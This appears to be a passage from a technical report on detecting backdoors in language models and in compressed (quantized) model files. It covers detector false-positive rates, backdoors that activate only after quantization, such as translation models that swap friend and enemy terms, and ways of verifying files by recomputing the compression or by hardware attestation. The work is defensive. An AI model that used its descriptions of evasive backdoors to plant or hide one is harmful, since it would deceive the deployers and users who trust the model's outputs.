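| Microsoft's scanner | Weights and activations | Candidate triggers | The trigger is a fixed phrase, and the model has memorized it |

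Guessing the wrong kind of trigger can make a detector useless. A trigger can be a phrase, a subject, or a fact such as the year being 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that aren't phrases, and simplified the task by assuming that the tester already knows what the backdoor does. Their methods worked on toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

Microsoft's scanner has a similar problem when the trigger is a topic, because a topic has no fixed wording for the model to memorize. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This tested the scanner's premise, not all four steps, but the later steps can use only what the model leaks.

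The tester also has to guess what the backdoor does. Only the last of the four steps in Microsoft's scanner depends on this guess. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure to spot repeated phrases and another to spot insecure code. A backdoor that gave slightly biased medical advice might not register on either, even if the scanner had found the right trigger.

BAIT came first in TrojAI's language-model round, with an AUC of 1.00, yet the programme's final report still calls language models an unsolved problem. The backdoored models in that round used fixed sentences as both triggers and responses, but Reese and colleagues are more worried about triggers that depend on an abstract idea or on the course of a conversation. Researchers have also built models specifically to pass these inspections, and for some kinds of network there are proofs that no efficient detector can work.

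A detector also needs a standard for what a clean model looks like, so the tester has to choose a reference population of clean models. Honest trainers use different data and settings. If the reference models don't reflect this variety, a clean but unusual model will look suspicious.

Khilar ran into this problem with the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. To decide whether a model had a backdoor at all, Khilar flagged any model that scored higher than every clean model. This raised no false alarms when all the clean models had the same training settings. But when Khilar tested six clean models, some trained at other learning rates, two were flagged, both trained at a quarter of the usual rate. Rescaling the weight differences to a standard size removed both false alarms without losing any detections of backdoored models.

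A tester could apply that correction without knowing the suspect model's learning rate. But Khilar discovered the need for it only by training clean models in a different way. Other differences in training, such as its length or the method used to update the weights, could cause false alarms that nobody has looked for yet.

Neural Cleanse needs no reference models because it compares a model's classes with each other, but this requires a reasonable number of classes. *CSO-LLM* uses a statistical test for outliers only when there are at least about five classes. With fewer, it uses a fixed threshold that somebody has to choose. BAIT also uses a fixed threshold. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often settled on other text that scored higher than the planted response, so it needed a second language model to judge whether the text looked suspicious. A chatbot without a backdoor may well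 have stock sentences of its own, for example for declining a request.

### How often a flag is right

If backdoors are rare, most of the models a detector flags may be clean. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor (an invented figure, as nobody knows the real one), and that a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, the detector would flag 90 of the 100 that have a backdoor and 9,990 of the 99,900 that are clean. Only 90 of its 10,080 flags, or 0.9%, would be right.

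In general, if b is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Since b is so small, the false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. Even a perfect detection rate would only raise the share of flags that are right in this example from 0.9% to 1%. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector has a false-positive rate that low, a researcher would need to test more than 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

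Published tests are far smaller, and they usually contain about as many backdoored models as clean ones, or more. The results for BAIT imply one false alarm among the 55 clean models that Shen and colleagues trained for their main comparison. That is a very good result, but if 1 model in 1,000 in a repository were backdoored, the same false alarm rate would mean that only about 1 in 20 flagged models had a backdoor. Some scanners raise far more false alarms. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, reports one that correctly identified four of five backdoored models but also labelled all 17 clean ones "suspicious".

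Running a second detector on the flagged models would still leave mostly false flags. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, 81 correct flags and 999 false ones would remain, so 7.5% would be correct. In practice the mistakes are likely to overlap, because an unusual model without a backdoor can trigger both detectors.

A detector that returns a trigger is more useful than one like MNTD, which returns only a score, because the tester can try the trigger out. If adding a meaningless phrase to ordinary requests makes the model write insecure code, the tester has found a real fault and no longer needs to rely on the detector's score.

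A pass can also be evidence that a model has no backdoor. In the example, the detector passes 89,920 models and 10 of them have a backdoor, so the risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,000. But this assumes that the 90% detection rate applies to the kind of backdoor the trainer used. If the detector can't detect that kind, the risk after a pass is still about 1 in 1,000.

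## Why a clean test of the original does not cover the compressed version

A detector's result applies only to the weights it tested, and most users run a compressed copy with different weights. Rounding the weights during compression can change a model's behaviour a great deal, even though each weight moves by only a tiny amount.

### Many source models, one compressed model

Suppose a model has two weights, 0.34 and 0.26. It answers "A" if the first exceeds the second by more than 0.05, and "B" otherwise. The difference is 0.08, so the original model answers A. Quantizing the model with a scale of 0.1 rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.1, so both become 0.3. Their difference is now 0, and the compressed model answers B.

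Any two weights between 0.25 and 0.35 also end up as 0.3 and 0.3. On a graph with one weight along each axis, these pairs fill a square. The source model answers A in one corner, which covers an eighth of the square, and B everywhere else. Yet all of these source models compress to the same model, which answers B.

In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, a preprint from August 2026, Dardini and colleagues call such a set a quantization behavioral equivalence class. If Q is a fixed quantization method and Q(M) is the compressed version of a source model M, the class is

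E(M) = { M′ : Q(M′) = Q(M) }

or, in words, every source model M′ that compresses to the same model as M. For two weights the class is a square and for three it is a box. A language model has billions of weights, so its class is a box with billions of dimensions. The length of each side is the range of values that round to the same number.

Their Proposition 1 states that two models in the same class, M₁ and M₂, can give different outputs on some inputs. The proof uses an input and a weight that affects the model's output on that input. Changing the weight within its range leaves the compressed model the same but changes the source model's output. Two values of the weight therefore give two source models with different outputs and the same compressed version. If the source model was nearly undecided between two answers, changing the weight can also change its answer. When M₁ and M₂ disagree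 on an input, their shared compressed model can agree with at most one of them.

Pruning also maps many models to one. If two source models differ only in the small weights that the compressor deletes, they become identical.

The proposition doesn't establish how large the difference is, and changing one weight out of billions by less than a rounding step would normally have no noticeable effect. A large change in behaviour requires many small changes to the weights that work together. Rounding errors are unlikely to combine this way by chance, but a dishonest trainer can arrange the weights so that they do.

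Compression can also change a model's behavior when nobody intends it to, as research on unlearning shows. Unlearning is extra training meant to make a model forget something, such as private text. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) describes a model that kept only 13% of its knowledge of some books after unlearning. Quantizing the model raised the figure to about 89%.

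The knowledge came back because unlearning had moved the weights only slightly. *QUAIL* (2026) explains that a weight that moves by much less than a rounding step will probably round to the same number as before. For example, a weight that moves by a tenth of a step has a 90% chance of rounding to the same number, if it was equally likely to start anywhere in its range. The compressed version of the "unlearned" model is then almost the same as the compressed version of the original. However, *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports a method whose effect survives 4-bit quantization.

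In principle, a tester could solve this problem by proving that the two versions' outputs never differ by more than a small amount. *QEBVerif* (2022) calculates such a limit for networks that recognize handwritten digits. *QVIP* (2022) proves properties of quantized networks directly, but the networks in its tests had fewer than 900 neurons. Language models are much larger, so in practice the tester has to run tests on the compressed version.

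### Two detectors, before and after compression

In 2021, Tian and colleagues measured how much difference it makes to test the compressed version. They trained three network designs, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNet, on each of two collections of small pictures. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures of ten kinds of object, and GTSRB has more than 50,000 pictures of 43 kinds of German traffic sign.

The backdoors became active after 8-bit quantization or after pruning. The trainer knew exactly how much the deployer would prune in some pruning tests and only a likely range in others. In each setting, Tian and colleagues compared five backdoored models, each with a different target class, with ten clean ones. They used MNTD, which compares a model with thousands of reference models, and Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small patch that acts as a trigger.

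Both detectors worked fairly well on ordinary backdoors, which are already active in the source model. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of at least 0.8 for every network and dataset. MNTD's AUC was above 0.8 for all but VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where it was 0.6 because its classifier didn't train properly.

Tian and colleagues made two versions of each compression-activated backdoor, a plain one and another meant to make the source model look more like a clean model. They tested compressed models only for the second version, and only on CIFAR-10. The table shows the AUC before and after compression.

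| Network | Compression | MNTD, source | MNTD, compressed | Neural Cleanse, source | Neural Cleanse, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Pruning, rate known | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| VGG-16 | Pruning, range known | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| VGG-16 | Quantization | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.48 | Not run |
| ResNet-18 | Pruning, rate known | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-18 | Pruning, range known | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
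| ResNet-18 | Quantization | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.60 | Not run |
| MobileNet | Pruning, rate known | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| MobileNet | Pruning, range known | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| MobileNet | Quantization | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.52 | Not run |

The contrast is clearest for ResNet-18 with a known pruning rate. On the source models, both detectors did about as well as guessing, with AUCs of 0.52 and 0.42. After pruning, both separated the backdoored models from the clean ones perfectly. Neural Cleanse also identified the correct target class in the pruned models, which it had mostly failed to do in the source models.

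Compression didn't always help detection. For VGG-16 with only a range known, Neural Cleanse did even worse on the pruned models than on the source models. MNTD had AUCs of 0.84 and 0.87 on two of the MobileNet settings before compression, so not every source model looked clean.

With only five backdoored and ten clean models, a detector that guessed could easily score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, so most of the differences among the source models mean very little. A perfect score requires ranking all five backdoored models above all ten clean ones, which only one in 3,003 random rankings would do. The improvement after compression is therefore real, at least for these detectors and a simple white-square trigger.

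Tian and colleagues didn't run Neural Cleanse on the quantized models because its search follows gradients, and rounding makes the gradients zero almost everywhere. A small change to a number usually doesn't alter what it rounds to, so the output stays the same and the gradient gives the search no direction to follow. They suggest that a standard trick from quantization-aware training might solve this, but didn't try it.

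Tian and colleagues also found that at the usual threshold, an anomaly index of 2, Neural Cleanse flagged six of ten clean MobileNet models trained on traffic signs. They therefore reported AUCs, which don't depend on a threshold, but a repository needs a threshold to decide whether to accept a model.

On traffic signs, MNTD scored source models with the plain version of the backdoor lower than clean models. For ResNet-18 with a known pruning rate, the AUC was 0.01, which means the detector ranked almost every backdoored model as cleaner than almost every clean one. Reversing its scores would therefore seem to give a nearly perfect detector.

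To find out why, Tian and colleagues trained models with compression in mind but without a backdoor, and compared them with ordinary clean models. On traffic signs, the AUCs were between 0.00 and 0.34, so MNTD gave low scores to the models trained for compression even when they had no backdoor. The low scores came from the way the models had been trained. A tester who reversed MNTD's verdicts would therefore have flagged clean models that had been prepared for compression.

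On CIFAR-10, the AUCs for most of these honest models were close to chance, but for VGG-16 they were between 0.72 and 0.81, so the honest VGG-16 models looked more suspicious than ordinary ones. Many trainers have good reasons to prepare a model for compression. If none of the tester's reference models were trained that way, the detector may flag an honest model or miss a malicious one.

### Translations that swap friend and enemy

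Dardini and colleagues tested two translation models in which quantization itself triggers a backdoor. The models, NLLB-200-1.3B and M2M100-1.2B, each have a little over a billion weights. They were tested on translating 1,000 artificial military messages from English into Ukrainian. The backdoor swaps words for friend and enemy, so a warning about an enemy position becomes a report of an ally there.

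They measured the share of friend-or-foe terms that each model reversed, and tested general translation quality with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a reference translation, from 0 to 100. NF4 is a 4-bit format whose sixteen values lie closer together near zero, where most weights are.

| Model | Version | Terms reversed | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200-1.3B | Source, 16-bit | 0% | 22.87 |
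| NLLB-200-1.3B | 8-bit | 55.96% | 17.32 |
| NLLB-200-1.3B | 4-bit (NF4) | 82.27% | 17.17 |
| M2M100-1.2B | Source, 16-bit | 0% | 33.42 |
| M2M100-1.2B | 8-bit | 83.32% | 27.13 |
| M2M100-1.2B | 4-bit (NF4) | 85.02% | 31.30 |

A tester who looked for exactly this fault in the source models would not have found it. At 4 bits, M2M100 reversed 85% of the terms and lost only about two BLEU points, so a deployer who checked only BLEU would probably have accepted it. The source models did show some signs of tampering, because preparing them had lowered their BLEU scores by five or six points. A tester who knew how well the models should translate might have noticed that drop with a strict quality check.

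Dardini and colleagues also tested two small chat models that summarize political texts. A separate model rated the political stance of the summaries on a scale from 0 to 1, and after quantization the ratings moved to the right by 0.22 to 0.33. These figures compare each compressed model with its original, so they don't show whether the original was neutral.

A test result in one 4-bit format may not hold in another. Dardini and colleagues took models whose backdoors targeted an 8-bit format and quantized them in three 4-bit formats. NLLB reversed 84% of the terms at 8 bits, 46% in NF4, and only 5% in each of the other two 4-bit formats. How much of a backdoor survives therefore depends on where a format places its values as well as on how many it has.

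The effect also depends on the model. M2M100 reversed 86% of the terms at 8 bits but only 5% to 6% in all three 4-bit formats. The drop may be partly because the model had become worse at translating, since its BLEU score on neutral text in NF4 was only 8.6. The shift in the political models nearly or completely disappeared at 4 bits.

Nobody has repeated this work, and each result comes from a single run. In two experiments, NLLB reversed 56% and 84% of the terms at 8 bits, so small differences in these figures are weak evidence. The messages were also artificial and followed templates, which may have made the backdoor easier to teach. Still, the experiments show that a source model can have no measurable fault of a given kind while its compressed version has a severe one.

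### Testing the form people run

Tian and colleagues compare the problem to a well-known software flaw in which an attacker changes something after a program checks it but before the program uses it. They propose testing the version that people will run.

Testing the compressed version ensures that a compression-activated backdoor is active during the test, but the tester still has to find it. Dardini and colleagues say that testing the quantized models would have exposed the problem in all their experiments. But they knew to count words for friend and enemy. A tester who doesn't know what to count has to use a general detector, and most of those were developed on full-precision models.

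A backdoor detector may not work at all on a compressed model. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tried five defences on ordinary backdoors in two ResNet-18 models, one for CIFAR-10 and one for traffic signs. At full precision, Neural Cleanse found both backdoors and the other four methods found neither. At 8 bits, all five methods missed both, although the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time.

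In the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse needed a patch of size 215.6 for the target class, compared with a median of 282.1. At 8 bits, it returned exactly 27.9 for all ten classes, probably because the search had no useful gradients to follow. Tian and colleagues had left these tests out for that reason. The backdoor may have been no better hidden than before.

The 4-bit results point to a partial solution. Pandey and Ye rounded the weights to 4-bit values but ran the model with ordinary full-precision arithmetic, which keeps the gradients. Neural Cleanse then found the backdoor in the traffic-sign model. It missed the one in the CIFAR-10 model, but rounding had cut that model's accuracy from 91% to 53%. A tester can do the same with any compressed file by converting its stored numbers back into ordinary decimals, though the test then leaves out any rounding of the activations.

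Pandey and Ye advise testers to scan a model before quantization as well as check the deployed version. Their study covered only two models and one kind of trigger, so it can't show how often the extra scan would help. Still, the advice makes sense, because an ordinary backdoor is also active in the source model, and current detectors may find it more easily there.

Following the rule takes more work when a model comes in dozens of versions and the tester doesn't know which one people will use, because results from one version don't reliably hold for another. In the two-weight example, a scale of 0.01 leaves both weights unchanged, so the answer is still A. At 0.1 the answer is B. At 0.2 the weights become 0.4 and 0.2, and the answer is A again. A tester who tried only the finest and coarsest versions would have missed the change. *QVIP* cites an earlier finding that real networks' resistance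 to small changes in the input also didn't steadily rise or fall with the number of bits.

Even without an attacker, formats can differ greatly in how they affect a model's refusals. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of six language models with seven levels of GGUF and two other 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. In nine combinations, text quality stayed about the same or improved, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of those nine used AWQ or GPTQ. None used Q4_K_M, the most common GGUF format, so a tester who tried only that format would have missed all nine. The largest model had about 7 billion weights, and language models judged many of the answers, so the exact figures need confirmation.

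These results also weaken one of the remedies Dardini and colleagues propose, which is to test a model in several formats and flag it if its behaviour is inconsistent. Honest compression can also produce large inconsistencies, so they are a good reason to look more closely at a model but don't show that anyone planted a backdoor.

If a scan takes an hour of computing time, testing 30 versions of one model takes more than a day. Testing more versions also produces more false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean files. If its mistakes on different versions were independent, a clean model with 30 versions would have only a 21% chance of passing every test. The real chance would probably be higher because versions of the same model have much in common, but a repository would still have to investigate many more flags than if it tested only the source.

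A repository can reduce the amount of testing by starting with the most widely used formats. Dardini and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of attacker. An outsider publishes a model for anyone to download and can only guess that people will use a common format. An insider, such as a supplier, knows what a particular customer uses. An outsider who wants to reach many people will probably target the same popular formats that the repository tests first. An insider can target a rare format, so the customer needs a test of the exact version it will run.

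If a repository tests one published Q4_K_M file, the result holds for everyone who downloads an identical copy. Users can confirm that their copy is identical by comparing checksums (short codes calculated from a file's contents). Someone who compresses the model with their own settings and calibration data may produce a file that nobody else has, so only they can test it.

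## Recomputing the compression from the original model

A tester who has both the source model and the compressed file can recompute the compression to check whether the file came from that model. This is arithmetic, so the tester doesn't need clean reference models, a guess about the trigger or any knowledge of the training. The check covers only the compression step.

### Checking one weight at a time

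The simplest version works for plain rounding. If the compressor moved each weight w to the nearest multiple of the scale s, the stored value q can be at most half a step away:

|w − q| ≤ s / 2

With a scale of s = 0.05, plain rounding can change a weight by at most 0.025. A weight of 0.237 stored as 0.25 is off by 0.013, which is within the limit. If it were stored as 0.30, it would be off by 0.063, so plain rounding couldn't have produced that value. *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (2025) gives this limit for a scale large enough to cover the whole range of the weights.

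Only one multiple of s lies within half a step of a given weight, unless the weight is exactly halfway between two, so a file that passes the test at every weight is the file that plain rounding gives. The tester also has to recompute the scale, because a larger scale would loosen the limit. With a scale of 0.15, for example, storing 0.237 as 0.30 would pass.

Many widely used methods don't round this simply, and honest files made with them can fail.

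One reason is clipping. If a 4-bit format stores the whole numbers from −8 to 7 and s = 0.05, the largest value it can hold is 0.35, so a weight of 0.50 is stored three steps too low. A larger scale would avoid this but would round all the other weights more coarsely, a trade-off that *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) describes. A program that searches for the scale with the smallest total error, as llama.cpp does for GGUF's k-quant types, may clip one large weight to reduce the error in the rest. *Signed Symmetric Quantization for Few-Bit Integers* (2026) splits the total error into a rounding part and a clipping penalty, and the half-step limit applies only to the rounding part.

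Other methods exceed the limit because they correct for earlier errors. According to *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025), GPTQ rounds the weights in order and adjusts those it has not yet rounded to offset each error. Suppose two weights, 0.237 and 0.235, always have equal inputs, so that only their sum of 0.472 matters. GPTQ rounds the first up by 0.013 to 0.25 and lowers the second by the same amount to 0.222, which rounds to 0.20. The stored sum is 0.45, which is closer to the true sum than the 0.50 that plain rounding would give by storing 0.25 twice. However, GPTQ's second weight is 0.035 from the original, so it fails the test.

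A compressor may also deliberately round a weight to the farther of its two neighbouring values, so that the errors of many weights cancel. In an example from *Product-Aware Deterministic Rounding for Quantized Matrix Multiplication* (2026), 3.7 may become 3 instead of 4, an error of 0.7 of a step.

Raising the limit to a full step would allow for this, but it would also give almost every weight two permitted values instead of one. A dishonest compressor could then make billions of choices between permitted values, which leaves plenty of room to change what the model does. For these methods, the tester has to repeat the compressor's actual procedure and check whether it produces the same file.

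### What determines the file

Re-derivation means repeating the compression and comparing the result with the delivered file. Software developers do the same with ordinary programs through "reproducible builds", in which an independent person recompiles the source code and checks that the result is identical to the published program. Liu and Tsai note that more than 96% of the packages in one version of the Debian operating system pass such tests.

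For GGUF files, Liu and Tsai write the compressed file Q as the output of a procedure T with five inputs:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

- W is the full-precision weights. Before compressing, a GGUF publisher usually converts the trainer's release to a 16-bit GGUF file, and W is this file.
- θ is the recipe, which sets the format of each tensor (one grid of weights within the model).
- C is the calibration input. For GGUF this is the importance matrix, or nothing if the compressor did not use one.
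- M is everything in the file apart from the weights, such as the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and the chat template, which wraps a user's message in the form the model expects.
- E is the build environment: the release of llama.cpp, the compiler that turned its code into a runnable program, the type of processor and the settings for arithmetic.

E belongs on the list because the same sum may not give the same answer on every computer. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can matter, and (a + b) + c may differ from a + (b + c). For example, on a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* discusses how the order of additions can change the result.

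The difference that matters for GGUF comes from combining a multiplication with an addition. On the same three-digit machine, 1.23 × 4.56 is 5.6088, which rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. Some processors can do both operations at once and round only at the end, which gives 0.0088. Whether a program uses this shortcut, called floating-point contraction, depends on the compiler and the processor.

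An error this small would not matter in a single weight, but it can change the numbers stored for a whole block by changing the block's scale. The program picks the scale by comparing many candidates, and when two are almost equally good, a difference in the last digit can decide between them.

Liu and Tsai compressed the same 16-bit file into four formats on two computers, an Apple machine with an ARM processor and a Linux machine with an x86 processor. Both ran the same release of llama.cpp without an importance matrix. Repeating a run ten times on one machine always gave identical files, but the two machines produced different files for three of the four formats. The exception was Q8_0, an 8-bit format that involves no search for scales.

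They then turned contraction off with a compiler setting, and the output in all four formats was identical on both machines. The setting barely affected quality. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was 10.750 with contraction off and 10.744 with it on, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. An outside developer had already reported the cause and proposed the setting to the llama.cpp project in July 2026. The proposal was still open in September, so programs built with the default settings can produce different output.

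Reproducible builds of ordinary software often differ only in harmless details, such as timestamps, that a tester can strip out before comparing. Here the weights themselves differ, so stripping out such details doesn't help. On the ARM machine, switching the setting changed about 0.22% of the weights in the Q4_K_M file.

### How many published files a tester can rebuild

Liu and Tsai found no complete record in any of the 198 popular repositories they examined, partly because GGUF has no field for the build environment. They therefore also searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for each repository. Nineteen cards named the release of llama.cpp used for compression, and 18 of those came from two publishers' standard templates. None named the compiler, the processor type or the contraction setting. Sixty mentioned a platform such as Apple Silicon, but always as advice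 on running the model.

It may still be possible to rebuild a file with a missing record if the source weights and the calibration input are obtainable. The count of 148 such repositories is lenient because, for fine-tuned models, it accepts the parent model's public weights, which are not the weights the compressor used. The count falls to 111 if the repository itself must supply a full-precision GGUF file.

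Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files published by the volunteer bartowski, the Q4_K_M and Q8_0 versions of four Qwen models with 0.8 to 7 billion weights. Bartowski had supplied the 16-bit files and importance matrices and named the llama.cpp release on the model cards. Using only this information, they correctly rebuilt one of the eight files, the Q8_0 version of the largest model.

Two missing settings, the recipe and the contraction setting, explained most of the failures. The label "Q4_K_M" on the card suggests llama.cpp's standard mixture of formats, but for the three smaller models the publisher had stored some tensors at full precision and others at 5, 6 or 8 bits. Once Liu and Tsai supplied both settings, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on the x86 machine.

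Five of the eight matched on the ARM machine. Two of the other three differed in a single tensor, in blocks where every weight was zero. The two processors store these blocks as different bytes that represent the same numbers, so an exact comparison can fail even when the models would behave identically.

The remaining failure was the Q4_K_M version of the 7-billion-weight model. Its publisher had used an older release of llama.cpp, which adapts to the processor it is built on. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and the best reproduced 170 of the 339 tensors. They saw the same problem in another model made with that release. Four honest rebuilds produced three different files, none identical to the published one. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with either published file.

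A tester can often recover the missing settings. The delivered file lists the format of each tensor, so the tester can copy the recipe from it. This worked for all 23 compressed versions of the smallest model, none of which had matched when Liu and Tsai used only the format named on the card. The tester can also guess the environment by trying several common builds. If no guess works, the tester learns very little. But a match found by guessing is as strong as any other evidence of a match, because a wrong procedure would practically never reproduce billions of bits.

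The calibration input is harder to recover. For the smallest model, Liu and Tsai reran the model on the text the publisher had used to make the importance matrix. All 186 entries covered the right number of tokens, but every importance value differed from the published one, by a median of about 0.005%. These differences changed 141 of the 335 tensors when they compressed the model with their own matrix. Turning contraction off did not help, and the publisher may have made the matrix on hardware they didn't try. A publisher who wants others to be able to repeat the compression needs to release the importance matrix itself, not just the text.

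Researchers who study calibration already keep records of this kind. *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026) compared two runs that differed only in their calibration samples, and saved each compressed model with its samples and settings.

The tester must also know where W came from. If the compressor altered the weights while converting them to a 16-bit GGUF file and then compressed that file honestly, re-derivation from the altered file would still succeed. Liu and Tsai repeated the conversion for only one model, using Qwen's published weights, and reproduced the publisher's 16-bit file bit for bit. Where this step works, a tester can check the whole path from the trainer's release to the compressed file.

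Patodiya's rebuilds of files in Ollama's library did cover the whole path. The four Qwen files matched, and so did the Phi-3.5-mini file, but only after Patodiya set 32 of its tensors to a lower-precision format that newer versions of llama.cpp no longer use for them by default. Patodiya's original check wrongly reported that every rebuild was different because it depended on the order of the tensors in the file.

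Liu and Tsai likewise compared tensors instead of whole files, because llama.cpp writes the importance matrix's file path, as it was on the computer of whoever compressed the model, into the finished file. A tester who compares only tensors should check the rest of the file separately, because researchers have shown that a backdoor can be put in the chat template without changing the weights.

The eight files all came from one careful publisher, so they are a favourable sample, and nobody has repeated the trial. But two separate groups have now rebuilt published files exactly, so the main obstacle for recent files seems to be missing records.

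### Why a signature is not enough

Some publishers sign their models. Tools such as the open-source Sigstore Model Signing compute a hash (a checksum) of each file and sign the list of hashes with the publisher's private key. Anyone can then check that a file came from the holder of that key and that nobody has altered it since it was signed.

If Qwen signs its full-precision weights, the signature doesn't cover a compressed file that somebody else made from them. Whoever compressed the weights could sign the new file, but that signature would be valid even if they had added a backdoor. It identifies the signer, and can't show that the numbers in the file are the result of compressing Qwen's weights.

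Liu and Tsai propose that the compressor instead sign a manifest containing hashes of the source weights and importance matrix, along with the recipe, the build environment and the remaining components. Independent rebuilders would test the manifest by repeating the compression and publish signed reports of whether they got the same file. The reports would go into an append-only public log, so a dishonest compressor couldn't delete unfavorable ones. Ordinary users could look up the result without rebuilding anything.

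Existing standards leave out some of the information needed to recompute the compression. One draft covers hashes of the source weights, the compressed file and the program that did the compression. The program's hash identifies it, but someone with a different type of processor can't use the hash to work out how to make an equivalent program. None of the standards that Liu and Tsai examined requires the calibration input.

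*Atlas* (2025) describes a broader system, in which a chain of signed manifests links each version of a model to its origins. It suggests that the chain could also record measured properties, including resistance to backdoors. Such a record would be only as reliable as the test used to measure the property.

### What a match proves

How much re-derivation proves depends on who was dishonest and whether honest rebuilders always get the same file. Liu and Tsai distinguish four cases:

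| Case | What re-derivation proves |
|---|---|
| The compressor altered the file, and all honest rebuilds agree | A mismatch exposes the alteration, and an honest file never fails |
| The compressor altered the file, but honest rebuilds can differ | A mismatch proves nothing alone; statistics can reveal many random changes but can miss a targeted one |
| The compressor chose harmful calibration data and then compressed honestly | Only which calibration input the compressor used |
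| The source model is malicious and the compression was honest | Nothing |

In the best case, changing a single bit makes the comparison fail. This guarantee is far stronger than any backdoor detector's, and it doesn't depend on what kind of backdoor the compressor used. It does assume that the manifest is accurate. A compressor who recorded the wrong release by mistake would also cause a mismatch, so a tester should ask for a corrected record before accusing anyone.

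Recomputing the compression doesn't detect any compression-activated backdoor that the trainer planted, because honest compression reproduces it. An exact match also doesn't mean that a file works, since Patodiya's copies were faithful but useless.

If a tester accepts small differences because honest rebuilds vary, a targeted alteration can go undetected. Liu and Tsai measured how much honest rebuilds differed and whether alterations stood out from those differences. Random changes stood out once there were enough of them, but a small change aimed at a particular output did not, even though it altered the model's answer. The tolerance must also cover every environment that an honest compressor might have used, so it gets looser as the list of possible environments grows. Liu and Tsai therefore recommend exact comparison, and they want llama.cpp to make it possible by turning contraction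 off by default.

### Checking only some of the blocks

Recomputing a large model takes time, so a tester might check a random selection of blocks. Suppose the file has N blocks, the compressor altered m of them, and the tester recomputes k chosen at random. The first block is unaltered with probability (N − m)/N. If it is, N − 1 blocks remain, of which N − m − 1 are unaltered, and so on. The chance of missing every altered block is the product of k such fractions:

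chance of missing = (N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − m − k + 1)/(N − k + 1)

The chance of finding at least one is 1 minus this product.

There is a quicker way to estimate it. Each altered block has a chance of k/N of being in the sample and so a chance of 1 − k/N of being left out. When m is small compared with N, the chance that all m are left out is close to

(1 − k/N)^m

If 10 of a file's 10,000 blocks have been altered and the tester recomputes 2,600, each altered block has a 74% chance of being left out. The chance of missing all ten is about 0.74^10, or 0.05, so the tester has to recompute more than a quarter of the file for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Liu and Tsai use a rougher formula, in which the chance of detection is at least 1 − e^(−km/N), and it gives a conservative figure of about 3,000 blocks.

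The tester would need to check about 300 blocks if the compressor had altered 100, but 9,500 if it had altered only one. Checking a sample therefore saves the least work when few blocks have been altered, and a careful attacker has good reason to alter few. The formula holds wherever the altered blocks are, as long as the compressor can't predict which blocks the tester will check.

Sampling is even less attractive at full scale. Liu and Tsai estimate that a model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered blocks, a tester would have to check about 800,000. That is only 3% of the file, but the tester also needs the matching source weights and proof that they are genuine. If the trainer published only a single hash for the whole source file, the tester must download all 14 gigabytes to verify those weights, and it may then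 be simpler to recompress the whole model.

With some methods, a tester can't check blocks separately. GPTQ, for example, carries errors forward, so the tester must recompute the earlier weights that affected a block before recomputing the block itself.

### Letting trusted hardware do the compression

Recomputing the compression requires the original weights, which a company may refuse to share, and a procedure that gives the same result every time. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that needs neither. The compression runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner can't read or change. The hardware can sign an attestation, a statement about which program ran on which inputs.

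Their procedure works as follows:

1. The protected environment starts from a published program and creates a pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs a statement that links the public key to that program.
2. The model's owner checks the statement, encrypts the source model so that only the protected environment can read it, and sends it in.
3. The program decrypts the model, quantizes it and computes a hash of each version.
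4. The hardware signs a statement containing both hashes, which goes into a public log. The owner gets the compressed model back in encrypted form.

Anyone who later receives a compressed file can compute its hash and look it up in the log. If the hash is there, the file came from the source model whose hash is in the same entry, and nobody outside the company needs to see the source weights. Small differences in arithmetic don't matter, because nobody repeats the compression. Liu and Tsai suggest attestation for GPTQ and other methods that run on graphics processors, where it may not be possible to reproduce the file exactly.

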